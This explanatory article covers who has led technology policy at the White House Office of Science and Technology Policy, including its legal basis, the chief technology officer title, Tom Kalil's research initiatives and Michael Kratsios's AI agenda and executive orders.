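# Who has led technology policy at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy

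## The post, its legal basis and its holders

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is a small office inside the Executive Office of the President, the staff offices that serve the president directly. Congress created it in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology. Most recent presidents have had a technology division within OSTP, which has worked on subjects from broadband to artificial intelligence (AI). Ethan Klein, a nuclear engineer who also holds the title of US chief technology officer (CTO), has led the division since December 2025. Earlier heads include Tom Kalil under Barack Obama, Michael Kratsios in Donald Trump's first term, and Alexander Macgillivray and Deirdre Mulligan under Joe Biden. The heads' titles differed in nearly every administration, and only some heads needed Senate confirmation.

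### What Congress created

Presidents had science advisers long before 1976, but a president could abolish the adviser's office at will. Richard Nixon did so in 1973, and the National Science Foundation and the National Security Council took over its work. Gerald Ford wanted to restore a White House science office by statute, and on 11 May 1976 he signed the National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act, Public Law 94-282.

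The act, which now forms part of title 42 of the U.S. Code, provides for a director and up to four associate directors. The president appoints them, and the Senate has to confirm them. The act requires the director to advise the president, evaluate the federal research effort, help coordinate it, and assist the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget and issues binding guidance to agencies. The associate directors perform whatever functions the director prescribes. None of these provisions reserves an associate directorship for technology, so the scope of the technology post depends on the director and president in office.

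None of those functions includes the power to give orders. The Congressional Research Service wrote in *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2019) that the director has no direct authority over federal agencies or OMB. An associate director, whose functions come from the director, can hardly have more. Directors still sometimes issue instructions. In February 2013 John Holdren, Obama's director, sent a memorandum requiring every agency that spent at least $100 million a year on research to write a policy for public access to the results. Agencies presumably comply with such a memorandum because they believe the director is acting for the president.

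### Associate director, deputy director and chief technology officer

A deputy director has weaker legal standing than an associate director, though the title sounds more senior. An associate director holds an office under the 1976 act and needs Senate confirmation, while a president or an OSTP director can make someone a deputy director without asking the Senate. One person can be both. Richard Russell, who handled technology under George W. Bush, was legally an associate director, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (2007) described him as its "Deputy Director for Technology" in that capacity. Kalil was only a deputy director, and the Senate never voted on him.

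The title of US chief technology officer (CTO) is newer. In November 2007, as a candidate, Obama promised to appoint the country's first CTO. His campaign wanted the CTO to secure government networks, spread good technology across agencies, open up government records and oversee a national wireless network for firefighters and police. On 18 April 2009 he gave the title to Aneesh Chopra, then Virginia's secretary of technology, and described the job more broadly, as promoting innovation to create jobs, cut health care costs and keep the country secure.

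Those are two different jobs. The Congressional Research Service, in *A Federal Chief Technology Officer in the Obama Administration*, called the first a kind of "supra-chief information officer" and the second an advocate for technological innovation. The information officer role overlapped with work at OMB, where Obama had already appointed a federal chief information officer, Vivek Kundra. The advocate role overlapped with OSTP, and the Association of American Universities urged Obama to keep a single science and technology adviser, with a strong associate director for technology and innovation under that adviser. By June 2010 the White House still had no formal position description for the CTO.

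Obama dealt with part of the overlap by giving Chopra both posts, CTO and associate director for technology at OSTP. He also made Chopra an assistant to the president, a White House rank that generally brings better access to the president. Holdren held the same title, so the two had equal White House rank even though Chopra was Holdren's subordinate under the 1976 act.

Obama nominated Chopra on 14 May 2009 (Obama, 2009, *Presidential Nominations Sent to the Senate*), and the Congressional Record (2009) lists his confirmation on 21 May, although some accounts date it to 7 August. The White House's official biography, *Aneesh Chopra*, gives 22 May as the day he was sworn in. The Senate confirmed him as associate director, and the CTO title did not require a vote.

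The next two CTOs, Todd Park and Megan Smith, were not also associate directors, so neither needed Senate confirmation. The reporting line also loosened, and Holdren told Congress in March 2014 that the CTO did not report to the OSTP director, although funding for the position came through OSTP. The Congressional Research Service noted that some policy experts worried this split would cause conflict. The split also meant that the best-known technology official in the White House could be someone other than the person running the technology division day to day, as was the case when Kalil worked alongside the CTOs.

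Congress wrote the CTO into law on 6 January 2017, two weeks before Obama left office. Section 604 of the *American Innovation and Competitiveness Act* added one sentence to the 1976 act, under which the president "is authorized to designate 1 of the Associate Directors" as "a United States Chief Technology Officer". This permits but does not require a president to name a CTO. A CTO designated this way must be one of the four Senate-confirmed associate directors, so Park and Smith would not have qualified. The sentence gives the CTO no duties, staff or money, though the Congressional Research Service had suggested in 2010 that Congress might define the role and fund it. A CTO's work therefore depends on what the president and the director assign.

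### How presidents filled the posts

Presidents have varied in how many of the four associate directorships they used. Bill Clinton had four associate directors, for science, technology, environment, and national security and international affairs. George W. Bush had two. His director, John Marburger, announced soon after taking office in 2001 that he would move environment and national security into the science or technology side. *From the Hill* (2002), in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that the plan worried scientists. Obama went back to four posts and renamed the technology one "technology and innovation", but some of the posts were vacant in early 2014. Trump had one associate director in 2019, for technology. His science and national security teams worked under "principal assistant directors", who did not need confirmation. Biden appointed no associate directors.

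Three people held the technology post under Clinton and Bush. The Senate confirmed Lionel "Skip" Johns on 5 August 1993, according to the American Institute of Physics, and he retired in October 1996. Duncan Moore followed after a year's vacancy, and Nextgov (1997) reported his confirmation in November 1997. The Congressional Record (2002) shows that the Senate confirmed Russell on 1 August 2002. Physics Today (1997) described the post as second at OSTP only to the director's.

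Since 2009 the senior technology officials at OSTP, including the CTOs who did not run the division, have been these:

| Name | Title | Dates | Confirmed by the Senate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aneesh Chopra | Assistant to the president, US chief technology officer and associate director for technology | May 2009 to February 2012 | Yes, 21 May 2009 |
| Tom Kalil | Deputy director for policy, later deputy director for technology and innovation | 2009 to January 2017 | No |
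| Todd Park | US chief technology officer | March 2012 to August 2014 | No |
| Megan Smith | US chief technology officer | September 2014 to January 2017 | No |
| Michael Kratsios | Deputy US chief technology officer | 2017 to August 2019 | No |
| Michael Kratsios | US chief technology officer and associate director | August 2019 to January 2021 | Yes, August 2019 |
| Alexander Macgillivray | Principal deputy US chief technology officer | 2021 to 2023 | No |
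| Deirdre Mulligan | Principal deputy US chief technology officer | 2023 to January 2025 | No |
| Ethan Klein | US chief technology officer and associate director | Since December 2025 | Yes, December 2025 |

Biden never named a CTO, so the senior technology officials of those years were "principal deputies" to an empty post. Klein is the first CTO since 2021, according to FedScoop's *Trump's chief technology officer Ethan Klein confirmed by Senate*. The Senate voted 53 to 43 along party lines, but the vote covered a whole batch of nominees, so it is little guide to what senators thought of Klein. Kratsios has moved up to director of OSTP. The Senate confirmed him in March 2025 by 74 votes to 25, according to Quiñones (2025), in *Senate OKs science nominee, advances budget pick*.

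### What a division head has to work with

A division head who cannot give orders to agencies has to work through committees, documents, meetings and other people's staff.

The main committee structure is the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which Clinton set up by executive order on 23 November 1993 to coordinate research and technology policy across federal agencies. The president formally chairs it and the heads of departments are members, but it rarely meets with the president or Cabinet members present. OSTP staff run its committees with lower-ranking agency officials, which gives a division head a regular way to bring agencies together. Johns was White House co-chair of three NSTC committees, according to HPDC's *Lionel Skipwith ("Skip") Johns*, a biography from a computing conference. A single Committee on Technology later oversaw much of the technology work. In September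 2013 it had twelve groups, on subjects as different as nanotechnology, internet governance and digital games. A separate Select Committee on AI followed in June 2018.

The NSTC also gives OSTP some reach beyond its own small budget. Congress appropriates nothing directly to the council, so the participating agencies pay for the coordination of joint programs. In fiscal year 2017 they contributed $18.4 million, more than three times the $5.5 million that OSTP itself received for 2019. But agencies need not follow the council. Some science policy experts have wanted it to have the standing of the National Security Council and to issue formal directives. It came closest under Clinton, when it issued six review directives to gather options for the president, who had that material when he made eight policy decisions. The Congressional Research Service found in 2019 that the council had produced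 nothing equivalent since.

Most of the people who do this work are on loan. In February 2012 OSTP had 93 people, of whom 41 were detailees from other agencies, which kept paying their salaries. Another 18 were fellows or people on exchange agreements. In April 2019 OSTP had 58 people, including 23 detailees, 10 others on loan, 20 career staff and 3 political appointees. Borrowing staff lets a division head build a team that OSTP's own budget could not pay for. But borrowed staff eventually leave, and some in the science community have argued for more career staff to preserve knowledge from one administration to the next. OSTP can also call on the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a research centre that has about 40 full-time employees and is funded by the National Science Foundation.

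Division staff also write reports and help draft executive orders. An order binds agencies because the president signs it, so helping to draft one is the closest a division head comes to instructing them. An order can also assign work to OSTP's own committees, as Trump's 2019 order on AI did when it made the Select Committee on AI partly responsible for coordinating its implementation. The White House needs no legal power to convene companies, and any promises they make there are voluntary.

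### The budget

The limits on OSTP are easiest to see in its role in the yearly budget. *The President's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, by the Congressional Research Service, described that role in four steps.

1. OSTP asks agencies what their research priorities should be, and interagency groups settle who will do what on shared problems. OSTP and OMB then write a joint memorandum that sets out the administration's research priorities and its criteria for research investment.
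2. Agencies prepare their budgets with the memorandum as a guide. OSTP advises them as they go, and gives most attention to agencies with large research budgets and to programs that cross agency lines. It does not review the proposals before they go to OMB.
3. OSTP and OMB check the proposals against the administration's plans. OSTP staff sit in when OMB's budget examiners present their findings to the OMB director, and they give agencies feedback while the agencies negotiate with OMB over funding.
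4. OSTP advises on the quality of the proposals and on how well they match the president's priorities. The president, the OMB director and the Cabinet make the final choices.

The first step is probably the most useful to a technology head, because agencies have a reason to include subjects from the memorandum in their budget requests. The memorandum does not itself allocate money, and an agency that neglects it answers to OMB. The Congressional Research Service has raised the possibility that Congress could let OSTP review research budgets before OMB receives them, and even let it shift funds between priorities. It also warned that agencies might resist, or avoid labelling programs as science and technology to escape the review.

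## Tom Kalil and the Obama technology division, 2009 to 2017

Tom Kalil worked at OSTP for all eight years of the Obama administration and led its Technology and Innovation division. He had studied political science and international economics. According to the Computer History Museum, he represented the Semiconductor Industry Association on trade issues with Japan before he entered government. In 1993, still in his twenties, he joined the National Economic Council (NEC), the White House staff that Clinton had just set up to coordinate economic policy. He handled technology there and rose to deputy director. He spent the George W. Bush years at the University of California, Berkeley.

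Kalil said in *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) that the Obama campaign asked him to run the transition team for OSTP. John Holdren, the incoming director, had never worked in government and asked Kalil to stay on as a deputy. Kalil at first expected mainly to advise Holdren on how to get things done. He then began hiring people for projects that interested him, and the division grew.

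### Titles and the split with the CTOs

Kalil held two titles at OSTP. He began as deputy director for policy and still used that title in his slides of 21 May 2012, *Science, Technology & Innovation For National Security* (Kalil, 2012). By 18 April 2013 he was signing as deputy director for technology and innovation, as in *Unleashing the Power of Big Data* (Kalil and Zhao, 2013). Chopra's departure in February 2012 had left the technology associate directorship empty, so the new title may have reflected Kalil's running of the technology side. *The Next Big Bet*, a profile in *On Wisconsin* from the summer of 2016, still used the older title.

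He was also senior adviser for science, technology and innovation at the NEC. His slides of 3 May 2013, *Unleashing the Power of Big Data* (Kalil, 2013), list both offices under his title. The second post probably helped him, because many of his projects needed economic officials as well as scientists, and he already knew how the NEC worked.

The CTOs had their own staff. In a talk at the University of Michigan's Ford School, Kalil said that OSTP had five main divisions, and that his covered technology and innovation while the CTO's covered matters such as the government's digital services. The White House's *Office of the Chief Technology Officer*, a page from Megan Smith's time, lists many more subjects for the CTO's team, including open data, telecommunications, patents, driverless cars and AI. Both divisions worked on large data sets. Kalil's promoted research on how to analyse them,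 while the CTO's worked on what they meant for privacy and civil rights. The line between the two was loose, and Kalil's staff used to joke about their own division, "If it's not technology, it's innovation." Roughly, Kalil dealt with what the government should pay researchers to invent, and the CTOs dealt with how the government used technology and what rules should apply to it.

### How Kalil worked

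Kalil called his job "influence without authority" and described how he did it in *Policy Entrepreneurship at the White House* (Kalil, 2017), an essay in the journal *Innovations*. He uses "policy entrepreneur" to mean someone who spots an idea for a policy, builds a coalition behind it and sees that agencies carry it out.

The work began with a goal and a list of people who could act on it. Kalil asked visitors to imagine fifteen minutes in the Oval Office with a president willing to telephone anyone. They had to say what their idea was, whom the president should call and what he should ask each person to do. Many visitors could say only that their subject was important and that the White House should make it a priority. Kalil's *The Magic Laptop Thought Experiment* replaces the phone calls with a laptop that makes any press release come true, provided that every organisation named in it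 could plausibly agree to its part.

A decision takes effect through a document such as an executive order, a regulation, a budget line or a call for research proposals, so Kalil next wanted to know who was drafting it. When colleagues asked how he got lines into the State of the Union address, he said he talked to the speechwriter. He also wrote drafts for other people, such as an email for Holdren to send when Kalil needed a Cabinet secretary's support. In an interview for Statecraft's *Three Principles for Running a White House Office*, he described giving similar help to agencies that had no expert on a subject and no money to hire one. His team would offer to find someone at no cost if the agency could supply a desk and a phone.

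A White House event then served as a deadline. Between the invitation and the event, Kalil's staff asked companies, universities and foundations what they would commit to, so that the president had something to announce. Kalil thought people gave more readily when they could see others doing their share. But he accepted that a company would not do something that cut its share price by 20 percent just because the White House asked.

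Kalil said the announcement was "maybe a third of the way" through the work. Some agencies took a presidential order seriously and others did the minimum, especially late in an administration, when they had more orders than they could carry out. So he ended meetings by agreeing on the next step and later checked whether anyone had taken it. He was also wary of reports, because a staff member could spend months on workshops, drafting and clearance for one that might change nothing. A University of Bristol summary of the essay, written by a staff member, lists spending too long on reports among his warnings, along with taking on too many projects at once.

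Kalil had about 20 people at any one time because, he told HKS Student Policy Review's *From Moonshots to Stagnation*, that was all the desk space he had. Many appointments ran out after about a year unless he renewed them, which limited the damage from a bad hire. He hired Maya Shankar, who had just finished postdoctoral research in neuroscience and wanted the United States to copy Britain's Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public policy. She started with no money but recruited 20 behavioural scientists and began 60 projects with agencies, and Obama signed an executive order that made the team permanent.

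### The Big Data initiative from idea to money

The Big Data initiative of 2012 is a full example of this method. The idea came from outside Kalil's division. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, had concluded that the government was investing too little in tools for handling very large data sets. Computer scientists had also written papers on the subject through the Computing Community Consortium, a group that helps the field agree on research goals. Kalil cited those papers in a White House blog post of 18 July 2011, *From Big Data to New Insights* (Gianchandani 2011, under the same title). By then OSTP had asked agencies to form a senior steering group and work out what to fund.

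Eight months later, on 29 March 2012, OSTP launched the initiative before a full auditorium at the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The White House's *Obama Administration Unveils "Big Data" Initiative* (2012) announced more than $200 million in new commitments from six departments and agencies:

- The Defense Department put its spending in the field at about $250 million a year, with $60 million available for new projects. Its research agency, DARPA, planned about $25 million a year for four years for software to analyse large volumes of data.
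- The Department of Energy committed $25 million to an institute that would bring together six national laboratories and seven universities.
- The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded a $10 million project at Berkeley and a $2 million training award, and invited research proposals jointly with the National Institutes of Health (NIH).
- NIH put 200 terabytes of data on human genetic variation on Amazon's cloud. Amazon stored the data without charge, and researchers paid only for computing.
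- The US Geological Survey announced grants for work on earth science data.

The release did not show how these items added up to $200 million, and the figure is best read as a total of different kinds of commitments. DARPA would spend its share over four years, and some of the rest was funding that researchers had not yet applied for.

Kalil wanted the initiative to be national and not only federal, so he next sought pledges from outside the government. In April 2013 NSF asked companies, universities and others which projects they would be willing to support. In slides the following month, Kalil suggested contributions such as new university courses, free software or company data for researchers, and gave autumn 2013 as the date for a high-profile event. The event, "Data to Knowledge to Action", took place on 12 November 2013.

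Some of the initiative's work lasted. NIH set up its own program, Big Data to Knowledge. In *Big Data is a Big Deal for Biomedical Research*, Kalil and Green presented it as a way to use biomedical data to improve diagnosis and treatment. The steering group published a federal research plan for the field in May 2016. It is harder to say how much science the initiative added, because agencies were already paying for similar work and data analysis was growing quickly in industry anyway.

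### Robotics, brain research and computing

Kalil's division worked on several other research initiatives, and the opening sums differed as much in kind as in size.

| Initiative | Announced | Opening money |
|---|---|---|
| National Robotics Initiative | June 2011 | Up to $70 million in research funding from four agencies |
| Big Data initiative | March 2012 | More than $200 million in commitments from six departments and agencies |
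| BRAIN Initiative | April 2013 | About $100 million in the president's budget request for 2014 |
| National Strategic Computing Initiative | July 2015 | None in the executive order; about $318 million in the budget request for 2017 |

The robotics initiative paid for research on robots that work alongside people in places such as factories, farms and hospitals. An executive order created the computing initiative and required agencies to plan together for much faster supercomputers. The Department of Energy, the Department of Defense and NSF were the lead agencies, and funding depended on later budgets.

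The BRAIN Initiative aimed to produce tools for watching large numbers of brain cells at work. At the time, scientists could measure a few neurons precisely or take a blurred picture of the whole brain, but could do little in between. Researchers brought Kalil the idea in late 2011 and 2012. He asked other scientists whether the tools were within reach and how much success would matter. He and Obama's speechwriters then reduced the difficult proposal to the phrase "Mapping the human brain". Obama raised the subject in his 2013 State of the Union address and launched the initiative that April. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which set aside about $1.5 billion over ten years for the NIH part. Kalil pointed out that Congress almost never commits research money for so long, since NIH normally gets its funds a year at a time.

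### The AI reports of 2016

The CTO's side of OSTP mainly handled AI policy in Obama's last year. In May 2016, Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who had become deputy CTO in 2015, announced four public workshops and a new subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council on machine learning and AI. The workshops, held between May and July, covered law and governance (Seattle), AI for social good (Washington), safety and control (Pittsburgh), and near-term social and economic effects (New York). OSTP also asked the public for written comments and received 161.

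Felten co-chaired the subcommittee with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. On 12 October 2016 it published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, with 23 recommendations. The report put federal spending on unclassified AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015 and $1.2 billion in 2016. It recommended that the government give priority to basic and long-term research, which companies have less reason to fund. It also recommended that industry keep the government informed of its progress and that the administration finish a single policy on autonomous weapons.

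The subcommittee wanted to adapt the rules that already covered products such as cars and aircraft rather than have a general law on AI. Most people who commented thought broad regulation unwise at that stage. Regulators would consider which risks AI added to a product and which it reduced. The subcommittee recommended that agencies bring in senior technical experts when they wrote such rules. It also called for AI researchers and safety engineers to build a mature field of AI safety engineering. It thought worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy, because research on safety and security in existing systems was also the best preparation for more powerful ones.

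Lynne Parker of NSF and Jason Matheny, director of the intelligence agencies' research arm IARPA, led the separate task force that wrote the first *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, published the same day. Its seven strategies covered long-term research, collaboration between people and AI, ethical and legal questions, safety and security, shared data sets, standards and the research workforce. The safety strategy went further than Felten's report and included research on keeping the goals of advanced systems in line with human values. The plan set aims for federal research but gave no agency a budget or research agenda of its own. It recommended a framework for carrying out the plan and a study of the AI research workforce. Later administrations updated it in 2019 and 2023.

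The third report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, followed on 20 December. Jason Furman's Council of Economic Advisers supplied much of the economics, and OSTP, the CTO, the NEC and the Domestic Policy Council also took part. Published estimates of the share of American jobs at risk over the next decade or two ran from 9 to 47 percent. The council calculated that automation would put pressure on 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour and only 4 percent of those paying over $40. The report recommended investment in AI, better education and training, and more help for workers who lost their jobs, including stronger unemployment insurance. Most of these proposals needed money from Congress, and Obama had a month left in office.

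### How much to credit to Kalil

Felten and the other leaders deserve the credit for the AI reports. Kalil has a better claim to the research initiatives, but he shares it with others. Neuroscientists proposed the BRAIN Initiative. Obama's outside advisers pressed for more spending on Big Data, as Holdren acknowledged in Physics Today's *White House seeks to get a handle on "big data"* (2012). Agencies supplied the money, usually from budgets that Congress had to approve. Kalil chose which ideas to push and got busy people to act on them. Most of the detailed evidence for his role comes from his own essays and interviews after he left, and he had good reason to remember the successes more than the failures.

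Kalil's clearest personal contribution may have come during the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Before the outbreak, Dan Wattendorf, a DARPA program manager, had told him about a faster way to develop treatments for new diseases. When Obama prepared an emergency funding request, Kalil had money for the work added, over the opposition of NIH and two other health agencies. By Kalil's account, the program supported early research at Moderna on the type of vaccine the company later used against COVID-19. Others might have funded that research, but the agencies that would normally have done so were against it.

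Kalil also had a sound case for prizes, where an agency pays whoever solves a problem instead of choosing a research team in advance. He worked with Congress on a law that let every agency offer prizes of up to $50 million, and by 2019 agencies had offered prizes more than 800 times. In one contest, a retired engineer in Peru won $25,000 from the Air Force for a way to stop a fleeing vehicle safely.

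Kalil achieved much less when he needed Congress and could not persuade it. He and a colleague wanted an agency like DARPA for education research, but key members of Congress refused. Congress also declined to create a visa for foreign entrepreneurs, so the administration relied on a regulation instead, which a later president could reverse more easily than a law.

E Pluribus Unum's *White House announces 200m in funding for big data research and development* criticized the Big Data money as relatively small beside the federal budget and the likely spending of large technology companies, though it welcomed the support for training. Kalil argued for starting small because federal money could attract other funders. He also worried about what would survive a change of president, and used to ask what would happen the day after every political appointee left. He wanted civil servants who believed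 in the work and, where possible, a law supporting it. The nanotechnology initiative he had helped start under Clinton did survive, and by 2019 it had received about $23 billion under four presidents.

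## Michael Kratsios in Trump's first term, 2017 to 2021

Michael Kratsios joined the White House at the start of Trump's first term as deputy US CTO and deputy assistant to the president, one rank below assistant to the president, the title Chopra and Holdren had held under Obama. He had studied politics at Princeton, with a focus on Hellenic studies, and had worked for the investor Peter Thiel as chief of staff and as a principal at Thiel Capital. The CTO post was vacant when he arrived, and OSTP had no director for almost two years.

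### An office without a director

In July 2017 Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that Kratsios was the office's public face but that Ted Wackler, a career civil servant, was formally in charge as acting director. Early in 2018 a White House official described a "triumvirate" of Kratsios, Wackler and the general counsel, Rachael Leonard, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Science Advisor, Age 31, Has a Political Science Degree*. Kratsios was the highest-ranking political appointee of the three, which probably gave him the most say over policy.

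OSTP shrank from 135 people under Obama to 35 by the end of June 2017, when the last scientists in its science division left. Part of the drop presumably came from detailees returning to their agencies. The staff grew to 45 later that year, but CBS News reported that most of them had no background in science. The total reached about 50 early in 2018. In April 2019 the new director, Kelvin Droegemeier, put it at 65 to 70 in AIP's *Transcript of FYI phone interview with Kelvin Droegemeier on 4/19/2019* (2019), somewhat above the Congressional Research Service's count of 58.

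The vacancy hurt technology policy less than science policy, because the senior political appointee was a technology official. Droegemeier said in the same interview that because OSTP had no director, it had not really been active on research security, the protection of university research from foreign interference.

The Senate confirmed Droegemeier, a meteorologist, on 2 January 2019. Trump had taken longer to name a science adviser than any president since Eisenhower, according to Axios' *Trump finally has a top science adviser* (2019). Kratsios then had a superior at OSTP and led technology, one of its three divisions along with science and national security. Some technology subjects were outside his division, and an official on the science side ran the teams for semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and high-performance computing. Kratsios's official White House biography, *Michael Kratsios*,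 lists advanced manufacturing among the initiatives launched under his leadership, but some of that credit belongs to colleagues.

### Confirmation and a second job at the Pentagon

Trump announced in March 2019 that he would nominate Kratsios as associate director. The Senate confirmed him on 1 August by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can stop. Senators took the nomination out of committee and approved it in a single motion with two appointments to the National Transportation Safety Board (Congressional Record, 2019). Trump then designated him CTO. MeriTalk's *Kratsios Confirmed as U.S. CTO* called him the first CTO to win Senate confirmation, but the Senate had confirmed Chopra to the same kind of associate directorship in 2009.

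The new title changed his daily work little because he had already been doing most of the job. Droegemeier did not plan to seek confirmation for the other two division heads, saying that the process was long and only 18 to 20 months of the term remained.

Senate confirmation probably mattered more in July 2020, when Trump also made Kratsios acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering. Federal law lets a president give an acting post to someone the Senate has already confirmed for a different one. According to the Benton Institute, his responsibilities there included DARPA, the Missile Defense Agency, the Space Development Agency and the military's laboratories. DARPA alone spent about $3.5 billion a year, more than 600 times OSTP's budget. For the last six months of the term, Kratsios ran much of the government's military research while also serving as its senior civilian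 technology adviser.

### The AI agenda up to the executive order

On 10 May 2018, OSTP hosted a White House summit on AI in American industry for more than 100 people from companies, universities and government. Kratsios told them that the administration would not try to solve problems that did not yet exist. The White House also announced the Select Committee on AI, led by officials from OSTP, NSF and DARPA.

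On 11 February 2019 Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which launched the American AI Initiative. Droegemeier took his official oath the same day, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Droegemeier Officially Sworn In As OSTP Director* (2019), so most of the preparation must have taken place while Kratsios was the senior appointee. The text, printed as the Federal Register's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), gave agencies five main kinds of work:

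- Agencies that paid for research had to treat AI as a priority in their budgets. Each year, within 90 days of receiving their money from Congress, they had to tell OMB and OSTP which programs the priority covered and how much they would spend on each.
- All agencies had to review their data and computer models for material that outside AI researchers could use. Six agencies with supercomputers had to give AI projects priority on them, "to the extent appropriate".
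- OMB had 180 days to write a memorandum on how agencies should regulate AI in the private sector. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had the same time to write a plan for technical standards.
- Agencies with fellowship and training programs had to consider AI a priority within them and prefer American citizens where the law allowed.
- The national security adviser had 120 days to organize a plan for protecting the American lead in AI from rival countries. The plan could be secret.

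Much of this left agencies free to decide how far to go. The order defined AI as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which was little help to agencies because they could apply it only if they already knew what counted as AI.

The order also shows how the White House divided responsibility. OSTP's committee coordinated the initiative, but OMB was responsible for the regulatory guidance and the national security adviser for the protection plan. In an interview with Statecraft (2025), Kratsios recalled that in the first term "science and tech was exclusively at our office". This fairly describes who set the general direction, but it overstates OSTP's role in regulation and security.

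Kratsios had even less direct power in telecommunications. He said he went around the world urging other governments to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, or to pay more for Ericsson's or Nokia's. China subsidized Huawei heavily, and no American company made such equipment. He concluded that buyers would not choose the best technology if a cheaper product did nearly the same job.

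### Research, principles and money

The Select Committee published an updated national AI research plan in June 2019. It kept the seven strategies of the 2016 plan and added an eighth, on partnerships between government, universities and companies. The administration had dropped many of Obama's policies, but it kept almost all of his research agenda for AI. NITRD's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), a page from the federal program that coordinates computing research, presents the update as part of the initiative.

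In May 2019 the United States and 41 other countries adopted the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. Kratsios led the American delegation to the meeting in Paris. The principles call for AI systems that are fair, transparent, secure and accountable, and that respect human rights and democratic values. They are not binding, which made them easier for an administration wary of regulation to accept. A month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them.

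OMB's memorandum applied the same caution to domestic regulation. It set out ten principles for agencies to weigh, including public trust, scientific integrity, fairness, and costs and benefits. It told agencies to avoid rules that needlessly held back AI and to consider alternatives such as pilot projects and voluntary standards. The memorandum did not cover the government's own use of AI, which Trump addressed in Executive Order 13960 of 3 December 2020. The order required agencies to list their uses of AI and to fix or retire any that broke its principles.

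In February 2020 the White House promised to double federal spending on non-defense AI research within two years. The baseline was the 2020 request of just under $1 billion, which the government could calculate because it had begun collecting figures from each agency. Trump asked Congress for about $1.5 billion for 2021. But the same budget would have cut NSF as a whole by about 6 percent, so part of the increase for AI would have come at the expense of other science. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, put the Biden administration's request for 2023 at $1.8 billion, still a little short of double the baseline.

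The most tangible result came in August 2020, when NSF and the Department of Agriculture announced the first seven national AI research institutes. The institutes were to receive $140 million over five years, about $20 million each. Universities led them, and their subjects included weather forecasting, farming, teaching, chemistry, physics and the foundations of machine learning.

### What agencies delivered

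Agencies met some of the deadlines in the 2019 order and missed others by a long way:

| Task | Responsible | Deadline | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the public which federal data would help AI research | OMB | 12 May 2019 | July 2019 |
| Plan for technical standards | NIST | 10 August 2019 | 9 August 2019 |
| Memorandum on regulating AI | OMB | 10 August 2019 | Draft in January 2020, final on 17 November 2020 |
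| Plans to follow the memorandum | Agencies with regulatory powers | May 2021 | Several still missing in September 2023 |

NIST consulted widely before writing its plan, and more than 400 people from government and industry attended its workshop. OMB's delay did more damage, because the final memorandum came out two weeks after Trump lost the election and agencies' plans were therefore due under a president who had not asked for them. GAO found that the departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Justice had produced plans by September 2023, but Agriculture, Homeland Security, Interior and Transportation had not.

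OSTP was partly to blame. The order applied mainly to "implementing agencies", which the leaders of the Select Committee had to choose. OSTP told GAO it had chosen 14 of the 23 civilian agencies GAO examined, but it had never announced the choice, and some agencies did not know they were on the list. OSTP officials replied that any agency with a member on the committee should have known. GAO recommended that OSTP issue a list of the agencies that had to follow the memorandum. OSTP disagreed, and the recommendation was still open in July 2024.

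Under the December 2020 order, 20 agencies reported 1,241 current or planned uses of AI for 2022, but 15 of the 20 lists had gaps or errors. The State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI. Of 23 agencies, ten had met every AI requirement that applied to them under the two orders and related laws and guidance, and twelve had met only some.

A year earlier, researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI had reached a harsher verdict in *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), which covered both orders and a related law. They could confirm from public evidence that the government had carried out fewer than 40 percent of the requirements, and 88 percent of the agencies they examined had not published a plan on regulating AI. They counted unpublished plans as missing, while GAO could ask agencies for documents. Both studies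 also cover nearly two years or more of Biden's presidency, so the failures are not all Kratsios's. Still, he helped build a system that relied on agencies to follow up on their own, and OSTP did not tell them they had to.

### Objections to Kratsios and to the order

Critics objected early on that a politics graduate was doing a scientist's job. Neal Lane, who had been Clinton's science adviser, argued that a president needs someone who can weigh conflicting technical advice in a crisis, such as an epidemic or an oil spill, and that Trump had no such adviser. Holdren told Government Executive (2018) that he had heard Kratsios was "intelligent and energetic and well-meaning", but thought Kratsios lacked direct access to the president. Droegemeier, a colleague who supported Kratsios's nomination, later said that Kratsios had done "a phenomenal job" of running OSTP in its early days.

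The objection applies more to Kratsios's role as stand-in science adviser than to his role as head of technology policy. Kalil had no technical degree either, and much of the division's work is persuading agencies and drafting documents. But Kalil worked under a physicist in an office full of scientists. Kratsios had neither in 2017, and his own skills could not make up for that.

Critics of the 2019 order focused on funding. The Associated Press (2019) noted that the order gave no funding details, at a time when China and other countries had pledged large investments. The administration correctly replied that only Congress could appropriate money. The order itself applied only "subject to the availability of appropriations". But a president can ask Congress for a specific sum, and Trump did not promise to double research spending until a year later. The order did require agencies to report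 their AI spending, which gave that promise a baseline.

### Lynne Parker

Much of the technical knowledge behind the AI agenda came from Lynne Parker, a roboticist at the University of Tennessee with a doctorate in computer science from MIT. While at NSF, she had helped lead the task force that produced the 2016 research plan. She joined OSTP in 2018 as assistant director for AI and later became deputy CTO under Kratsios. Her presence answers part of the complaint about Kratsios's training, at least while OSTP was writing the 2019 order.

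In January 2021 she became the first director of the National AI Initiative Office, which Congress had created within OSTP to coordinate federal AI work and support its advisory committees. It did so in a defense bill that Trump vetoed for reasons unrelated to AI, and it overrode the veto on 1 January. The office opened on 12 January, eight days before Biden's inauguration. OSTP's director appoints the office's head without a Senate vote, which made it easy for the new administration to keep her.

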